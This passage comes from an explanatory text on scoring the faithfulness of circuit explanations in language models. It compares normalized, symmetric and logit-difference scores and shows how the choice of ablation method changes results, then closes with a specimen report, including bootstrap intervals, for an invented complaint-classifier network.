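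| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 215% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 132% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −157% | 0% |

On question 2, the model did better without the question than with it, so the denominator is negative. The 132% therefore means that the circuit did worse than the model, though it looks like overshoot. The symmetric score avoids this confusion because it uses only the sizes of the differences.

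However, the symmetric score also clips negative values to 0%. Questions 1 and 3 both get 0%, although the circuit is 0.14 away from the model on one and 1.09 away on the other. A small denominator no longer ruins the average, but it can still reduce a question's score to 0% when the difference is modest. Clipping also raises the average score of useless circuits. If half of them score 20% on the ordinary scale and half score −20%, clipping raises their average from 0% to 10%. Wu and Barez's random circuits averaged roughly 10% to 20% on questions like these, so a symmetric score needs to be compared with the score of a random circuit of the same size.

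Wu and Barez also tested whether the score is useful for choosing where to intervene. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed gender bias, they switched off gender-related features in the best-scoring and worst-scoring of ten circuits. The bias, measured as a difference in logits, fell by 0.81 with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst. This supports using the symmetric score to choose where to intervene, but doesn't show that it works better than the ordinary score.

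Penalising overshoot doesn't stop errors from cancelling across inputs. The label-only explanation leaves the average loss unchanged, so it scores 100% on both scales if the evaluator averages the losses before computing the score. For the invented network that was right 90% of the time, computing the symmetric score on each input against a uniform guess and then averaging would give 82%, the share of answers that the swaps left unchanged.

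### Scoring with logit differences

Most circuit studies use the logit difference instead of cross-entropy. This is the correct answer's logit, or raw score, minus the logit of a chosen incorrect answer. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it is 0 when the network gives both answers the same probability. Like cross-entropy, it needs a label to identify the correct answer.

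The benchmark normalises logit differences in the same way as losses:

score = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (intact model − fully ablated model)

The incorrect answer is the one that would be right for the replacement prompt. The original study of the indirect-object circuit divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. A score of 0% therefore means no preference between the two names, which is equivalent to a uniform guess between them.

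The scores can be very different even though the formulas look alike. With two possible answers and a logit difference of d, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^−d). The next table compares the scores when the intact model has a logit difference of 4 and the baseline has a logit difference of 0, meaning no preference between the answers.

| Explanation's logit difference | Score from logit differences | Loss (nats) | Score from losses |
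|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 150% | 0.002 | 102% |
| 4 | 100% | 0.018 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.127 | 84% |
| −2 | −50% | 2.127 | −212% |

Logit differences have no upper limit, so extra confidence in a correct answer keeps raising the score. The loss can't fall below zero, which leaves little room for overshoot when the model is already good. Confident mistakes raise the loss much more than extra confidence in correct answers lowers it.

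Logit differences therefore cancel more easily. If an explanation has a logit difference of 10 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half, the average is 4 and the score is 100%, although half of the answers are wrong. The same explanation scores −55% on the average loss. A logit difference also depends only on the two chosen answers, so an explanation can score 100% even if it gives most of the probability to a third answer.

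The label-only explanation scores 100% here too, as long as the swaps preserve both the correct answer and the incorrect one it is compared with. Logit differences have one practical advantage over KL divergence, which can come out infinite when tiny probabilities are rounded to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports this problem for a small Pythia model. Computing with log probabilities throughout would normally prevent it.

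### How the ablation method changed circuit scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%, while varying one choice at a time. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation. They were also lower when the researchers ablated at every position in the sentence instead of only where the circuit's description called for it. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components raised the score. The version closest to the circuit's description had a median score well over 100%.

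The ablation method can also change what "nothing explained" means. In one test, the model had to identify which of three sports an athlete plays. With every component set to its average, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resampling instead, it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport.

The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program instead of trained. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which preserves it because positions are the same in every input. When the researchers tested three automated search methods against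 the resampling circuit, all three found it perfectly. The methods had appeared to fail only because earlier work judged them against the zero-ablation circuit.

Later benchmarks standardized many of these choices. Mueller and colleagues give every test example a fixed replacement prompt, use the same formula and circuit sizes throughout, and keep a private test set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same two measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the circuit-model distance to compare search methods on Llama 3.1.

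A shared convention makes scores comparable, but the choice of replacement prompt still affects which part of the model's behavior a circuit explains. Wu and Barez object that some of the benchmark's replacements for multiple-choice questions only change the option labels, for example from letters to numbers. A circuit found this way mostly shows how the model matches labels to options rather than how it works out the answer. Their own replacements remove the question, so their circuits cover the link between the question and the options.

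### Ranking methods and judging one explanation

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that cross-entropy and KL divergence are useful for comparing autoencoders but give no absolute measure of faithfulness. A reader can see that a KL divergence of 0.3 nats is better than one of 0.4, but can't tell from either number whether the explanation is good.

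One proposed measure for image classifiers is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the explanation's probabilities. This is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two outputs match. In one test, an autoencoder's explanation gave the same top answer as the model on 99.2% of images, but on average almost a fifth of the probability (0.195) would have had to move.

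They also tested the measures by gradually randomising a perfect explanation. When they randomised only the importance of each concept, the top answer still matched on 97.5% of images, while the difference in probability rose to 0.86. One earlier measure gave the explanation a perfect score because it didn't use the importances.

Their measure is easier to interpret than a KL divergence, but how small the difference needs to be still depends on the explanation's intended use. Their full method also applies only to a network's final layer, although anyone can compute the difference in probability wherever both sets of outputs are available.

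### A specimen report

The score also needs a margin of error. One way to get it is to resample the data:

1. Draw as many examples as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each example's model loss and explanation loss together.
2. Recompute the average losses, the baseline and the score.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

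If the examples come from a few sentence templates, the evaluator should draw whole templates, because drawing individual prompts would make the result look more certain than it is for new templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* shows that GPT-2 small used different circuits for different templates of the same task, with almost no overlap between some groups.

The following report describes an invented network that decides whether a customer's message is a complaint.

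The test set has 4,000 separately written messages, 30% of them complaints. The explanation describes what each of three attention heads computes. We tested it with causal scrubbing, using 20 sets of replacement messages drawn from the same data, and averaged the losses before dividing. We did not clip any scores.

The intact network has a loss of 0.050 nats, the explanation 0.210 and the label-only control 0.051. Three randomly chosen heads, given the same claims, have a loss of 0.640.

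| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Explanation's score | 95% interval | Label-only control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies in the test set | 0.611 | 71% | 66% to 77% | 99.8% |
| Uniform guess | 0.693 | 75% | 71% to 80% | 99.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 2.100 | 92% | 91% to 94% | 100.0% |

With class frequencies as the baseline, the explanation scores 74% after recalibration, and the random heads score −5% without recalibration. The explanation matches the network's answer on 95% of the messages that the network classifies correctly, but on only 12 of the 36 that it gets wrong.

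On messages like these, and with this kind of replacement, the explanation preserves about 71% of the network's improvement over always predicting the class frequencies. It accounts for most of the network's success at recognising complaints, but not for most of its mistakes.
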